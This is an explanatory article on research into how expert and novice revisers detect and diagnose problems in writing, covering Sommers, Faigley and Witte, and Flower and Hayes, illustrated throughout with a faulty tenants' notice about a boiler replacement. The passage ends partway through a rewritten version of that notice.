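# How expert and novice revisers detect and diagnose problems in writing, and what reviewers find in AI prose

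## What revisers look for and how researchers measure it

Revision is any attempt to improve a text or the plan for it, from correcting a spelling to changing the argument. For most of the twentieth century, American writing teachers treated it as copy-editing, according to a review of the early research in *Revision* (Guislain, 1988). Serious study of what revisers do began only in the 1970s. Most studies since then have compared "experts", usually professional writers or editors, with "novices", usually first-year university students, though the definitions vary between studies. Researchers commonly find that experts look for problems with argument, structure and audience, while novices mostly correct words and sentences. Since 2025, researchers have asked similar questions about people and AI systems that review text written by AI.

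Scholars disagree about how much the word "revision" covers. Many teachers use it only for large changes and call corrections to spelling, grammar and word choice "editing". Haar, in *Definitions and Distinctions*, finds this distinction useful in the classroom. A broader definition works better for comparing revisers, because it includes a person who corrects three spellings and stops, and it is useful to know that they stopped there. Haar quotes the education researcher Jill Fitzgerald, who counted any change at any point in the writing process, including changes a writer makes mentally before putting down a word. In 1987, the psychologist John Hayes and his colleagues defined revision as an attempt to improve a plan or text. By their definition, a person who reads a page carefully for faults and changes nothing has still been revising. Haugaard and Dam-Jensen point out that researchers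 use "revision" for both the mental process and the changes on the page. Much of the difficulty in measuring revision arises because researchers have the changes but want to know about the mental process.

### Local and global problems

Suppose that the manager of a block of flats pins this notice in the hall:

1. The new boiler will cut the building's heating costs by a fifth and pay for itself within six years.
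2. The contractor gave the lowest of three quotations and will recieve payment only when the work is complete.
3. The work will take place on Tuesday, and the hot water will be off all day.
4. The engineers will connect the new boiler to the old tank and test it before they leave.
5. Because the old boiler will run until the evening, there will be no break in the hot water.
6. Every tenant must leave a key with the caretaker by Monday evening, because the engineers need to reach a valve in each flat.

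Sentence 2 has a misspelling, "recieve". In sentence 4, "it" could mean the boiler or the tank. Sentences 3 and 5 contradict each other about the hot water. The remaining fault is in the text as a whole. The manager has written for the landlord, who cares about costs and quotations, and has left the one thing that tenants must do until the end. Sentences 1 and 6 are both fine on their own, and a reader could check all six sentences for grammar without noticing this problem.

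The misspelling and the unclear "it" are local problems, which a reader can see and fix within a word, phrase or sentence. The wrong audience and the buried instruction together form a global problem, a fault in argument, structure, purpose or fit to the reader that is visible only across a large part of the text. The contradiction has features of both, because a reader can fix it by deleting sentence 5 but can see it only by comparing two sentences. A study that counts everything beyond the single sentence as global will therefore report more global detection than one that reserves the term for audience and structure.

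Some problems are harder to find than others, partly because they require more of the reader. Guislain reproduces a scheme from Hayes and his colleagues that pairs each kind of problem with the reading skill needed to detect it. A reader can catch a spelling mistake just by decoding the words. Noticing an unclear "it" requires working out what the word refers to, and noticing a contradiction requires drawing inferences from one statement to another. To notice bad organisation, a reader must work out what the writer was trying to do. To notice an unsuitable tone or level of difficulty, the reader must consider what someone else needs, and a reader who already knows the subject may miss what would confuse that person.

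What revisers find also depends on what they think revising includes. Hayes and his colleagues called this often unspoken idea the task definition. Someone whose manager asks them to "check the notice" may take that to mean proofreading and never consider who the notice is for. So a reviser may miss a global problem because they could not see it or because they were not looking for it, and a count of missed problems alone does not distinguish between the two.

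### Detecting and diagnosing

Detection is noticing that something in a text is wrong, whether or not one can say what. Diagnosis is recognising a detected problem as one of a known kind, or seeing it as "a meaningful, familiar pattern", a phrase Becker takes from the research in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*. If one reader of the notice says, "This reads oddly," and another says, "This addresses the wrong reader," both have detected the global problem, but only the second has diagnosed it.

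The second reader's diagnosis, "wrong reader", suggests finding out what the right reader needs, putting that first and cutting what only the landlord wants. The second reader can move sentence 6 to the top, delete sentences 1 and 2 and keep most of the rest. Becker calls this route diagnose and revise. The first reader, who noticed only that "this reads oddly", can leave the notice alone or write a new one, which Becker calls detect and rewrite. Rewriting may well work if the new notice happens to begin with the key, but it might equally begin with the boiler's price again, because the first reader hasn't identified that as a problem. A rewriter also has to plan and phrase new text all at once, which Becker notes can overload working memory when the task is complex.

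Other remarks fall between these two. "The beginning is boring" is closer to a diagnosis than "this reads oddly", and "the important part comes too late" is closer still, though a reader who stops there may move sentence 6 and leave the landlord's quotations in place. According to Guislain, Hayes and his colleagues hold that a reviser's picture of a problem can be anywhere from ill-defined to well-defined, and they reserve the word "diagnosis" for the well-defined end. Researchers who count diagnoses therefore have to choose a cutoff within a continuous range. A good diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a good repair, since a reader may know exactly what is wrong and lack the skill to fix it.

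### Sorting the changes: Faigley and Witte's taxonomy

Revisers detect and diagnose problems mentally, and only their changes appear on the page. Early researchers often sorted these changes by size, from a single word to the whole text, assuming that bigger changes affect meaning more. But size is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Changing "off" to "on" in sentence 3 of the notice replaces one word and reverses what tenants learn about their hot water, while a manager could rephrase all of sentence 6 without telling anyone anything new.

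Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, two American writing researchers, proposed in "Analyzing Revision" (1981) to sort changes by their effect on meaning. Their first division is between surface changes, which neither bring new information into a text nor remove old information, and text-base changes, which do. Each divides again:

- **Formal changes** are surface changes of the copy-editing sort: spelling, punctuation, abbreviation, format, and tense, number or modality.
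- **Meaning-preserving changes** are surface changes that paraphrase what is already there.
- **Microstructure changes** are text-base changes that add or remove content but would leave a summary of the text as it was.
- **Macrostructure changes** are text-base changes that would alter the summary.

Within every category except the formal one, Faigley and Witte distinguished six operations: addition, deletion, substitution, permutation (reordering), distribution (spreading the content of one unit over several) and consolidation (gathering several into one). The same operation can therefore be trivial or drastic, and the summary test identifies the drastic cases.

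Some repairs to the notice sort easily and others do not.

| Change to the notice | Category | Would a summary change? |
|---|---|---|
| "recieve" becomes "receive" | Formal | No |
| "test it" becomes "test the boiler" | Meaning-preserving, if readers could already infer the boiler | No |
| The manager cuts "within six years" | Microstructure | No |
| The manager deletes sentence 5 | Microstructure or macrostructure | Depends on how full the summary is |
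| The manager cuts sentences 1 and 2 and opens with the key | Macrostructure | Yes |

If "it" was ambiguous, "the boiler" gives the reader information that the old sentence did not, so the revision counts as a text-base change rather than a surface change. Deleting sentence 5 is harder to classify. The deletion wouldn't change a one-line summary ("tenants must leave a key by Monday"), but it would change a two-line summary that mentions hot water, so two coders can disagree even if both read the notice correctly.

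The most awkward case for the taxonomy is a manager who moves sentence 6 to the top and changes nothing else. Because all the information is still there, the taxonomy classifies the move as a meaning-preserving permutation, which is a surface change like the spelling correction. Yet the move fixes half of the global problem, and it may be the most useful change for a tenant hurrying through the hall. A change's category does not always match the level of the problem it fixes, so a count of macrostructure changes is only an approximate measure of attention to global problems.

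Researchers have nevertheless kept using the scheme. Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2025), in *UNIT*, collected 24 taxonomies of edit intentions, containing 232 categories in total, and placed Faigley and Witte's first in the lineage. They also found that only 58.6 percent of the categories had both a definition and at least one example. Faigley and Witte's punctuation category has neither. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in their survey of the field, *Making Revisions Understandable*, still present the division between surface and meaning-changing edits as the usual starting point.

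### Counting changes between drafts

The oldest way to measure revision is to compare two drafts and count the differences. The 2026 survey by Lan and colleagues describes how researchers now do this with software. They split both drafts into units such as sentences or paragraphs, match each unit in the old draft to its successor in the new one, and mark what differs within each pair. A person or a program can then label each difference. The method requires few resources and works on thousands of documents, and the writers need not know about the study.

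Counts of revisions depend heavily on the unit used. *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of revised student essays with each change labeled by purpose, counts changes both by sentence and by smaller units. The average draft has 11 content changes and 8 surface changes when counted by sentence, but 14 content changes and 17 surface changes when counted by the smaller unit. The same students therefore look mainly concerned with content in one count and with surface in the other. A likely reason is that one large content change contains several small wording changes, which the finer count picks up separately.

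Lan and colleagues warn that older software, which compares strings of characters, often misses paraphrases and moved passages. When the manager moved sentence 6 from the bottom of the notice to the top, such a program could have recorded an unrelated deletion and insertion. That record would not show that the manager had thought about the tenants.

Even a perfect count of changes would leave out the reasons for them, the problems a reviser saw but chose not to fix, and anything the writer corrected before writing it down. A manager who realises before starting to type that tenants will read the notice has already made an important revision, but it leaves no trace. Guislain makes this objection to the early studies in general, and one of them supports it. In 1980 Lillian Bridwell had a hundred students in their last year of school describe a place in one class period and revise the description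 in another, and independent judges rated the results. One of the least revised papers earned high marks, while the most heavily revised ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom. The number of changes is therefore weak evidence of how well someone revises.

### Listening to revisers think aloud

To learn the reasons, researchers ask people to talk while they work. *A Cognitive Model of the Writing Process in Adults* (Hayes and Flower, 1983), the final report of a project at Carnegie-Mellon University, describes a typical session. The writer sits in a quiet office, and the experimenter turns on a tape recorder and hands over an envelope containing a topic and an intended audience. For about an hour, the writer works and says whatever comes to mind. One writer opened the envelope, found an assignment on abortion for a Catholic weekly, and said "This is a killer." The researchers then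 transcribe everything, including each "um" and pause, and study the transcript, called a think-aloud protocol, together with the essay and the writer's notes.

Hayes and Flower had writers think aloud while composing new text, but the technique also works for revising, and it can distinguish the two readers of the tenants' notice. The reader who thinks "this reads oddly" and the one who thinks "this addresses the wrong reader" might both revise the notice to start with the key, and only the transcript would show that one of them knew why. In *The Revision of Syntactic Errors Related to Complex Sentences in French L1*, Roussel and Boivin had 16 advanced secondary-school writers think aloud while revising a text of their own and one prepared for the experiment. The researchers traced separately how the students detected, diagnosed and corrected syntactic errors.

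However, a protocol records only what the person says, which Guislain notes is a portion of what goes on in the mind. Some revisers probably leave more unsaid than others. An experienced editor may correct "recieve" without a word, or move sentence 6 too quickly to say why, and a researcher who relies on the transcript alone will record no diagnosis. A talkative beginner who revises much less well can leave a much fuller record. Talking may also alter the work, since a person who has to keep talking may look for things to say. Because each hour of speech takes many hours to type out and code, protocol studies tend to be small.

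### Planting problems

Researchers can't tell what a reviser missed from a count of changes or a transcript, because neither lists the problems in the text. Some researchers therefore plant problems in a text, or identify those in an already faulty one, before giving it to readers and recording which ones each reader finds. The tenants' notice, with four planted problems, each at a known level, could serve as a small test of this kind, with each reader scored out of four.

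The score misses any problem that is not on the researchers' list. A reader who objects that sentence 6 does not explain how tenants will get their keys back has found a real weakness but gets no credit for it. Unless the researchers also count false alarms, a reader who underlines every sentence gets full marks. Global problems are harder to score because they have no location. A reader who puts a question mark beside sentence 1 may have detected that the notice is meant for the wrong person, or may only doubt the figure of a fifth. A mark in the right place is enough to show that a reader has detected a misspelling, but for a global problem the researchers usually need the reader's own words as well.

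Researchers also need to count detection and removal separately, because writers can remove planted problems they never noticed. Someone who throws the notice away and writes another will get rid of "recieve" without having seen it. Becker reports that in a study by the writing researcher Linda Flower and her colleagues, the expert writers detected 58 percent of the planted problems, but 91 percent were gone from their finished revisions.

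Researchers also have to add up the problems that reviewers find. Suppose a text contains 20 planted problems, 12 local and 8 global, and two reviewers read it.

| | Local problems found (of 12) | Global problems found (of 8) | All problems found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 11 (92 percent) | 1 (12.5 percent) | 12 (60 percent) |
| Reviewer B | 6 (50 percent) | 6 (75 percent) | 12 (60 percent) |

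Both score 60 percent. Reviewer A is an excellent proofreader but missed nearly everything wrong with the argument and the structure. Reviewer B missed half the small errors but would have told the manager to rewrite the notice for the tenants. The total is 0.6 times the local rate plus 0.4 times the global rate, because the researchers chose to make 60 percent of the planted problems local and 40 percent global.

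Changing the weights breaks the tie. If each reviewer kept the same detection rates for local and global problems, then on a text with 16 local problems and 4 global ones, A would find about 76 percent of the total and B 55 percent. On a text with 4 local problems and 16 global ones, A would fall to about 28 percent and B would rise to 70. An overall detection rate therefore means little without knowing the mix of problems in the text.

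Reporting the two levels separately removes this difficulty, but the global rate is then based on a small number of problems, because global problems take a lot of work to plant and a short text has room for only a few. With 8 global problems, finding one more raises a reviewer's global rate by 12.5 percentage points, and with 2 it raises the rate by 50.

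## Students and experienced writers revise their own essays

For *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, Nancy Sommers (1980) had people write and revise their own essays, without planting any problems in them. She compared the drafts and asked the writers about their changes. The leading accounts of writing at the time divided it into stages and put rewriting last, which Sommers suspected was why so few researchers had studied revision.

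Sommers studied 20 first-year students at Boston University and the University of Oklahoma, all in the first semester of their introductory writing course, and 20 experienced writers from Boston and Oklahoma City, including journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote an expressive, an explanatory and a persuasive essay and rewrote each one twice, producing nine drafts per writer and 360 in all. Sommers interviewed the writers after the final revision of each essay.

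Sommers sorted the changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme, meaning the extended statement of one idea). She also used the interviews to rank each writer's primary, secondary and tertiary concerns on a "scale of concerns", and checked whether the ranking changed between drafts.

### Rewording and restructuring

Most of the students did not use the word "revision", which they considered their teachers' word. They spoke of scratching out, marking out, redoing or reviewing, and they mostly described replacing words. One student would decide that a word was "so bland or so trite" and get a thesaurus. In their drafts, too, students mainly substituted and deleted words and phrases, and they seldom added or reordered anything. Their ideas changed only when they tried out two or three different introductions. They stopped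 revising once they were satisfied that they had broken no rules, such as "Never begin a sentence with a conjunction."

The experienced writers talked about finding the argument. One said that revising meant taking a piece apart and putting it back together. The group made changes at all four levels, most often the sentence, and used all four operations, mostly addition and deletion. From these counts alone, a reader might wrongly conclude that experienced writers care mainly about sentences.

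The interviews show why that impression is misleading. One experienced writer, revising an essay on the energy crisis, cut public examples and added private ones, expecting these to be less controversial and therefore more persuasive. A coder could record this as a few deleted and added sentences, but the writer was thinking about the audience, which is a global concern.

The students were most concerned with vocabulary, and repetition was among their biggest worries. The experienced writers put the form of the argument first and their readers second. In the first round they concentrated on narrowing the topic and settling their ideas, and later they gave more attention to style, though Sommers stresses that they never attended to only one thing. One of them compared herself to Con Edison, New York's electricity company, during the 1977 blackout. For two drafts she shut down as much of her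 "editing generator" as she could, and in the third she shut down some of her "idea generators" so that she would finish the essay.

The scale comes from interviews, so it measures what writers said they cared about. They were describing essays they had already finished, and the professionals had had years to learn how writers are supposed to talk about revision. One professional, for example, told Sommers that a piece of writing "is never finished, just abandoned", a saying usually credited to the poet Paul Valéry. Sommers also describes the main patterns without giving counts, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were or how much individual writers varied.

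### Students who sensed that something was wrong

Sommers disagreed with the many teachers who believed that students revised so little because they were unwilling. When she asked students why they had not changed more, they repeatedly gave much the same answer: "I knew something larger was wrong", but they didn't think moving words around was likely to help. If that is accurate, the students had detected a problem without diagnosing it. They knew how to change a word or a phrase, but not how to reorder a line of reasoning or ask what their readers needed.

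Their handling of repetition fits this account. The students noticed repeated words but not repeated points. Suppose a student writes in one paragraph that exams cause stress and in another that exams cause stress in teenagers. If the student changes the second "stress" to "anxiety", the sentences sound better, but the essay still makes the same point twice, and the repeated word that could have revealed the problem is gone.

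At the end of the article, however, Sommers writes that students "do not see the incongruities" between what they intended and what they wrote. This is hard to reconcile with students knowing that something larger was wrong. Perhaps they felt a vague unease but could not see a specific mismatch. The evidence for that unease is also weak, because Sommers gives the quotation as a summary of many answers. Students explaining to a researcher why they didn't change more also had a reason to say they had noticed something. Students also told her that they saw no reason to revise when the writing came easily.

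Sommers thought students revised narrowly because their teachers had taught them to. She said they wrote for a teacher who would comment in the margin on separate parts of the essay and point out broken rules. She based this on what students told her and did not report observing any classes. Wall and Petrosky, in *Freshman Writers and Revision*, surveyed 248 students in 22 composition classes at the University of Pittsburgh in 1979, and their results partly support her. About half the students said their schools had often or sometimes required them to correct their errors, but about 70 percent said they had seldom or never had to revise in any other way. About 60 percent said their classes seldom or never discussed revision.

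Other survey answers suggest that some teaching went beyond correcting errors. When asked to describe a teacher who had helped them understand revision, 73 percent of students gave a positive answer, and about nine in ten of those mentioned something other than error correction, though the question assumed that such a teacher existed. The better writers did not report spending appreciably more class time on revision than the weakest ones, but they had practised more kinds of writing. Narrow teaching may therefore explain why students in general revised narrowly, but it does not explain well why some did better than others.

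The average students provide the most useful evidence on Sommers's claim. They valued revision more than any other group did as a way to bring out central ideas and reorganise main points, but they reported changing mostly sentences or smaller units. They apparently knew that revision could include structure but did little to revise it. This fits a lack of methods better than a narrow definition of the task. Later researchers tested the task-definition explanation by changing the instructions. Wall and Petrosky caution that a survey of this kind records what writers think they do. Their students were also not the ones Sommers interviewed.

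In a 1979 study summarised by Guislain, Sharon Pianko offered a different explanation. None of her 17 student writers attempted a major revision, and after observing and interviewing them, she concluded that they wanted to finish school writing quickly. A student who does not care about an essay and one who does not know how to restructure it may well hand in similar drafts.

### Experts revise students' essays

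In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte compared smaller groups: six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. They assumed that these groups represented rising levels of ability. According to Guislain, the inexperienced students made mostly surface changes, which neither add nor remove information. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, so measuring skill by the amount of revision would rank the experts lower.

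When Faigley and Witte also asked the experts to revise the inexperienced students' essays, the experts made more macrostructure changes, the kind that would alter a summary of the text, than the inexperienced writers did. A plausible explanation is that the experts could already find global problems but had left fewer of them in their own drafts. Sommers had all her writers suggest revisions to a composition by an anonymous author, which might have allowed her to check this, but she did not report those suggestions separately.

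The experts' two tasks differed in two ways, because the students' essays were presumably weaker than the experts' own and were also written by other people. It is easier to cut a stranger's favourite paragraph than one's own. A reviser may also misread what a stranger was trying to do and replace the argument with a different one, which counts as a macrostructure change even if the original argument was sound. Each group also had only six people, so one unusual writer would account for a sixth of its data.

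Faigley and Witte warned that the number and kind of changes writers make depend on much besides skill, including the reason for writing, the genre, the length of the text, and the writer's familiarity with the subject and the audience. They thought these factors so important that writing skill might partly consist of responding to them.

The same warning applies to Sommers, who regarded experience as the main difference between her groups. The groups must also have differed in occupation, and probably in age and in what they wanted from the exercise. Writing a persuasive essay is close to ordinary work for a journalist and to homework for a first-year student. Guislain reports that Richard Beach had already found a similar divide among 26 third- and fourth-year college students. Those who changed their drafts extensively saw revision as a chance to reformulate them, while those who changed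 little saw it mainly as surface editing. So students at about the same stage of education can differ in much the way that Sommers's two groups did.

### Heavy revision and good writing

Lillian Bridwell's 1980 study avoids some of these complications because its hundred students were all twelfth graders. They described a place in one class period and revised the description in another. Guislain reports that 57 percent of their changes were at the surface or word level. The students made more high-level changes when they had more time, so writers may seem more concerned with words in a short lesson than they would over a week.

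The percentage also depends on how many small corrections a writer makes. Suppose two students each make 6 high-level changes, but one makes 8 small corrections and the other makes 24. Small corrections then account for 57 percent of the first student's revisions and 80 percent of the second's, though the second student may just be worse at spelling.

In Bridwell's study, the second drafts were longer and better than the first, so revising seems to have helped, although the papers with the most changes were not reliably the best. Sommers did not rate the essays in her 1980 study. Guislain thinks it was probably safe to assume the experienced writers produced the better essays. Even if they did, they may have started with better first drafts, and ratings of the final versions alone would not show which changes had improved the essays.

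Sommers had readers judge the drafts in one case, described in *Intentions and Revisions*. Rita, a first-year student, was writing a magazine article on the biggest mistakes that parents make. She chose domineering parents as her subject within minutes, then spent forty minutes, a third of her composing time, on five versions of her introduction. For the second draft she wrote a sixth, which added "carefree" and "athletic" parents. Her composition teacher had criticised her for writing introductions that were too brief and giving too few examples, and Rita had concluded that more was better. Ten independent evaluators judged the second draft worse than the first because the new examples led away from her point about domineering parents.

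Rita had added content, so a coder comparing the drafts would have credited her with more than surface changes. But she added it to satisfy a rule about introductions, and it created a new problem of focus. A change of content is therefore weak evidence that the writer has looked at the argument as a whole.

*Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021) compared four groups of students who used different versions of a revision tool. Because earlier work had linked content changes to better essays, the researchers expected the group that made the most content changes to improve most. Instead, that group improved less than any other, including the group with the smallest share of content changes. The numbers of content and surface changes did not differ significantly between the groups, so the result does not show that content changes are harmful.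 The researchers attributed the better scores to the feedback some students received.

Small changes may also be related to quality. In *The Effects of Revision Instruction on Eighth Graders' Persuasive Writing*, Wise found significant correlations between the quality of pupils' essays and their revisions at the surface, word and sentence levels.

### Problems that writers see and leave alone

The students in these studies rarely make global changes, but they may still see global problems. In Bridwell's model of revision, as Guislain describes it, a writer rereads the text and may sense that it differs from what they intended. The writer then decides whether to change anything, and if they decide not to, the drafts contain no evidence that they sensed a problem.

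In 1985 Witte argued that writers who work out a problem in a "pre-text", a version still in their heads, may have little or nothing left to change on paper. This could explain why the experts in his study with Faigley changed less than the advanced students, though he and Faigley had no record of what the experts had planned.

Suppose four managers write a notice about a new boiler, and none of them makes a global change between the first draft and the last.

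| Manager | What happened | Does the final notice bury the instruction about the key? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Never noticed that the notice suited the landlord better than the tenants | Yes |
| B | Sensed that something was wrong but did not know how to fix it | Yes |
| C | Diagnosed the problem but left it, because the notice had to go up at once | Yes |
| D | Thought about the tenants before typing and put the key first | No |

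A researcher who counts global changes will score all four managers zero. Manager A needs help noticing the problem, manager B needs help diagnosing it, manager C needs more time, and manager D needs nothing. Sommers's students resemble B if they really knew that something larger was wrong, and A if they did not see the incongruities. The researcher could identify D by reading the final notices, but would have to ask A, B and C what they had noticed to tell them apart.

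Walter, a published writer and writing teacher whom Sommers studied alongside Rita, knowingly left a problem in his opening until he had finished the draft. His article on parents began with an anecdote about an admired family whose four children had come to grief. Halfway through the draft, he realised that the anecdote was about parents who had raised their children on ideas about child rearing instead of living relationships with them. He waited to revise the opening so that he would have a structure to revise it against. He only put brackets around a sentence about the children's musical instruments, which he had thought a "nice bourgeois detail".

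In his second draft, Walter cut the instruments and described the parents' liberal politics and their favourite psychologists. A researcher who collected only his first draft would have seen a polished anecdote with one sentence in brackets, and could not have told that Walter already knew what was wrong with it.

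## Students, teachers and professionals revise a letter with planted problems

Sommers's writers revised their own essays, so each group had different faults to find. Linda Flower, John Hayes, Linda Carey, Karen Schriver and James Stratman instead gave students, teachers and professional writers the same text. They published the experiment in 1986 as "Detection, Diagnosis, and the Strategies of Revision", and a longer account of their model of revision followed in 1987.

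A college coach had written a letter to a colleague about taking part in college sport. The participants had to turn this letter, which contained planted problems, into a handout for first-year students. The researchers also drew on think-aloud protocols.

Revisers could not complete this assignment by proofreading alone, because correcting every sentence would still leave a letter written for a coach. A coach writing to another coach can leave out much that a new student needs to know, and may include much that is of no use to the student. The instructions said who the new readers were, so not knowing the audience could not explain a failure to adapt the letter for them.

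### Problems that disappeared unnoticed

Becker reports that the expert writers in this experiment detected 58 percent of the planted problems, and that 91 percent of the problems were gone from their finished revisions. Becker gives no detection rate for the students, no separate rates for local and global problems, and no group sizes. The 58 percent figure therefore cannot show how far ahead the experts were, or whether they were better at finding local or global problems.

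The two percentages show how many problems the experts removed without noticing them. Of every 100 planted problems, the experts noticed 58 and missed 42, but only 9 remained after revision. Even if all 9 were among the 42 they missed, the experts removed the other 33 without noticing them, which is 79 percent of the problems they missed. If the 9 were all problems the experts had noticed and decided to leave, then they removed all 42 of the problems they missed.

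Flower and her colleagues explained this with two rules. Under the rule of precedence, a reviser who discovers a global problem gives it priority and stops searching for others. An editor who realises that the tenants' notice addresses the landlord has little reason to keep checking the spelling in a sentence about quotations, because that sentence will be cut. Under the rule of density, a reviser who keeps finding problems decides that rewriting the whole text is more efficient than fixing them one at a time.

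A high density of problems can greatly lower a reviser's detection score. Suppose a page has 18 evenly spread problems, and fixing each takes three minutes while rewriting the page takes thirty. Rewriting is faster once there are more than ten problems. A reviser who has found 6 in the first third of the page can estimate that there are about 18 in all, and can sensibly stop reading and start rewriting. The researchers would then record a detection rate of 33 percent, even though the reviser made a good decision. A proofreader who worked through the whole page might score twice as high but finish later with a worse text.

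A reviser following the precedence rule should stop commenting on small faults soon after naming a large one, while a reviser following the density rule should stop after a run of faults of any size. The two rules are hard to tell apart with this letter because the participants knew from the assignment that it addressed the wrong reader. An expert could have decided to write a new letter before finding any faults in this one. The experts' 58 percent may therefore be lower than they would have scored on a letter that needed only minor corrections.

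The students had more difficulty detecting the planted problems, and they added many new ones as they tried to rewrite the letter. A count of removed problems does not include the new ones. If two people each remove 18 of 20 planted problems but one of them adds 7 new ones, they get the same removal score, even though one letter has 2 problems and the other has 9.

Becker takes the new problems as a sign of weak detection, particularly when the students were deciding which intentions to plan around and which strategies to use. Weak detection would explain why the students left the new problems in place, but it explains less well why they wrote so many. The number of new problems could equally reflect poor planning or the difficulty of composing a handout.

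### What revisers think the job is

In 1981 Flower and Hayes published a general model of writing in which planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing could interrupt one another at any time. They divided reviewing into evaluating and revising but said little about how either worked. The 1986 and 1987 versions describe reviewing in more detail. The diagram that Guislain reproduces shows the processes of revision down one side and the knowledge that guides them down the other. The reviser defines the task, evaluates the text, forms a picture of each problem, chooses a strategy and changes the text or the plan.

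The task definition comes first because it determines what the reviser will look for. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) explains that he and his colleagues meant it to account for differences in how people approach revision. Revisers may aim for elegance or accuracy, attend to local features, global features or both, and plan to read the text once or several times. Hayes describes the definition as a kind of plan stored in memory that can vary between people and, depending on the situation, within one person. For example, an editor might critique the argument a month before printing but only proofread the day before.

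A reviser's definition of the task can also change during the work. A manager may start by checking the notice for spelling, then hear a tenant in the hall ask, "Do we have to do anything?" and begin to read it differently. Guislain uses this part of the model to argue that teachers can change how students define a task by changing what they tell them and what they ask for.

In the protocols, experts knew more about how to plan a revision, knew more possible problems to look for, and set goals to suit the purpose and the readers. Novices did not plan a comprehensive approach, and they based their goals more on general rules. Rules can mislead even a careful student. Guislain describes two students, observed by the researcher Thomas Newkirk in 1981, whose criteria kept them from making revisions their texts needed. One left out important detail for fear of boring the reader, and the other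 resisted changes, believing there was only one way to express an idea.

### Reading for faults

Hayes and his colleagues divided evaluation into reading to comprehend, reading to evaluate and reading to define problems. People who read for different purposes notice different things. In Hayes's example, a writer who reads an article as a source for other work extracts the gist and pays little attention to spelling, grammar or ambiguity, which an editor of the same article has to catch. Skilled readers can therefore miss obvious errors when they are not reading to find them.

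Earlier models, including Lillian Bridwell's, started revision from a mismatch between the writer's intention and the text. That was too narrow for the letter, because its revisers hadn't written it and had no original intention to compare it with. They could work out what the coach had probably meant, or judge the letter by general standards such as clarity, and the 1987 model allows for both. It also allows a reviser to judge a plan before writing any text from it. Hayes and his colleagues thought that this might be the most important kind of evaluation for producing good revisions, and that experts' advantage lay in paying more attention to their plans. If they were right, a score for planted problems leaves out much of what the experts did best, because it measures how they evaluated the letter, not how they evaluated their plans for the handout.

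Guislain's full list of reading skills and the problems they expose has nine entries, shown here with examples from the tenants' notice.

| Reading skill | Problem it exposes | Example in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decode words | Spelling | "recieve" |
| Apply knowledge of grammar | Grammar | None, though "the engineers needs" would be one |
| Apply knowledge of meaning | Ambiguity and unclear reference | "test it" in sentence 4 |
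| Draw factual inferences | Faulty logic and inconsistency | The hot water in sentences 3 and 5 |
| Use knowledge of the world | Errors of fact | The saving of a fifth, if no boiler could achieve it |
| Apply the conventions of the genre | Faulty text structure | The instruction comes last, although notices usually put it first |
| Infer the gist | Incoherence | The first five sentences do not lead up to the request for a key |
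| Infer the writer's intentions and point of view | Disorganisation | The manager needs keys but starts with money |
| Consider what the audience needs | Unsuitable tone or complexity | Details of quotations that tenants cannot use |

The notice's main global fault is that it is written for the wrong reader, and this fault produces an example in each of the last four rows. A reviser therefore has several chances to find it. For example, someone who has never thought about tenants may still know that notices normally begin with the instruction. But researchers have to decide whether a reviser who points out all four examples has found four problems or one.

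Hayes and his colleagues found that novices were less likely than experts to infer the gist, infer the writer's intentions or consider the reader's needs. These skills belong to the last three rows, so novices who lack them find fewer problems even before they decide how to fix any. Guislain suggests that decoding and grammar may be more automatic for them.

Flower and her colleagues compared diagnosis, which turns an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one, with skill at chess. They cited research in which masters looked no further ahead than ordinary players but planned better moves. On this view, an experienced editor who glances at the notice and thinks "wrong reader" has recognised a pattern from earlier documents, much as a master recognises a position. The editor may need no more time or effort than a novice who thinks "this reads oddly".

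### Choosing what to do about a problem

The model gives a reviser five options. Three of them leave the text as it is for the moment.

To **ignore** a problem is to let it stand. Experts sometimes did this for a reason. For example, a manager may leave "test it" alone because no tenant will care which piece of equipment the engineers test. Inexperienced writers often ignored problems because they did not know what else to do.

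To **delay** is to leave the problem for later. Walter, the published writer in Sommers's study, did this when he put brackets around his sentence about musical instruments and went on with the draft.

To **search** is to look for more information about the problem. The contradiction in the notice calls for a search, because the manager can't tell from the text which statement is true and has to ring the contractor. Deleting sentence 5 would make the notice consistent, but if the old boiler really will run until the evening, the manager would be deleting the true statement and keeping the false one.

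The other two options, to **rewrite** and to **revise**, change the text. Only revising depends on a diagnosis, which the reviser uses to pick a remedy from what Hayes and his colleagues called a means-ends table, a store of learned procedures that match kinds of problem (the ends are their removal) with ways of fixing them. For the notice, part of such a table might look like this:

| Diagnosed problem | Remedy |
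|---|---|
| Unclear "it" | Repeat the noun |
| Two statements that conflict | Find out which is true, then correct or delete the other |
| Important point too late | Move it to the beginning |
| Wrong reader | List what the right reader must know or do, put that first and cut what only the other reader wants |

Most editors could not recite their table of faults and remedies, which exists only in their heads. The idea of such a table comes from research on problem solving. Faigley (1986), in *Competing Theories of Process*, traces Flower and Hayes's approach to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who explained human problem solving by analogy with a computer that processes information. In this approach, a solver compares the present state with the goal and chooses an operation likely to reduce the difference. In this model, diagnosis helps because a reviser has to know which row of the table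 to look in. A reviser can still diagnose a fault correctly and fail to fix it if the row contains no remedy.

The reviser can also change the plan. The manager might decide that the landlord and the tenants need separate documents, and move the sentences about costs to a letter. That decision would look like a large deletion in a count of changes to the notice.

Becker reports that experts knew at once that they had many choices, and Guislain adds that they chose among them according to the purpose of the text. Novices used a few rules for most of the problems they found. Both experts and novices sometimes rewrite instead of revising. Becker says that novices tend to choose rewriting because they expect it to be easier, while the rule of density describes experts who rewrite and is meant to explain their success.

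### The tenants' notice, rewritten and revised

Suppose that an assistant reads the notice, feels that it is clumsy, and writes a new one without working out why:

*We are replacing the boiler on Tuesday, which will cut heating costs by a fifth. The engineers will test everything before they leave, and we will keep any interruption to the hot water as short as possible. They will also need to get into your flat, so please leave a key with the caretaker.*

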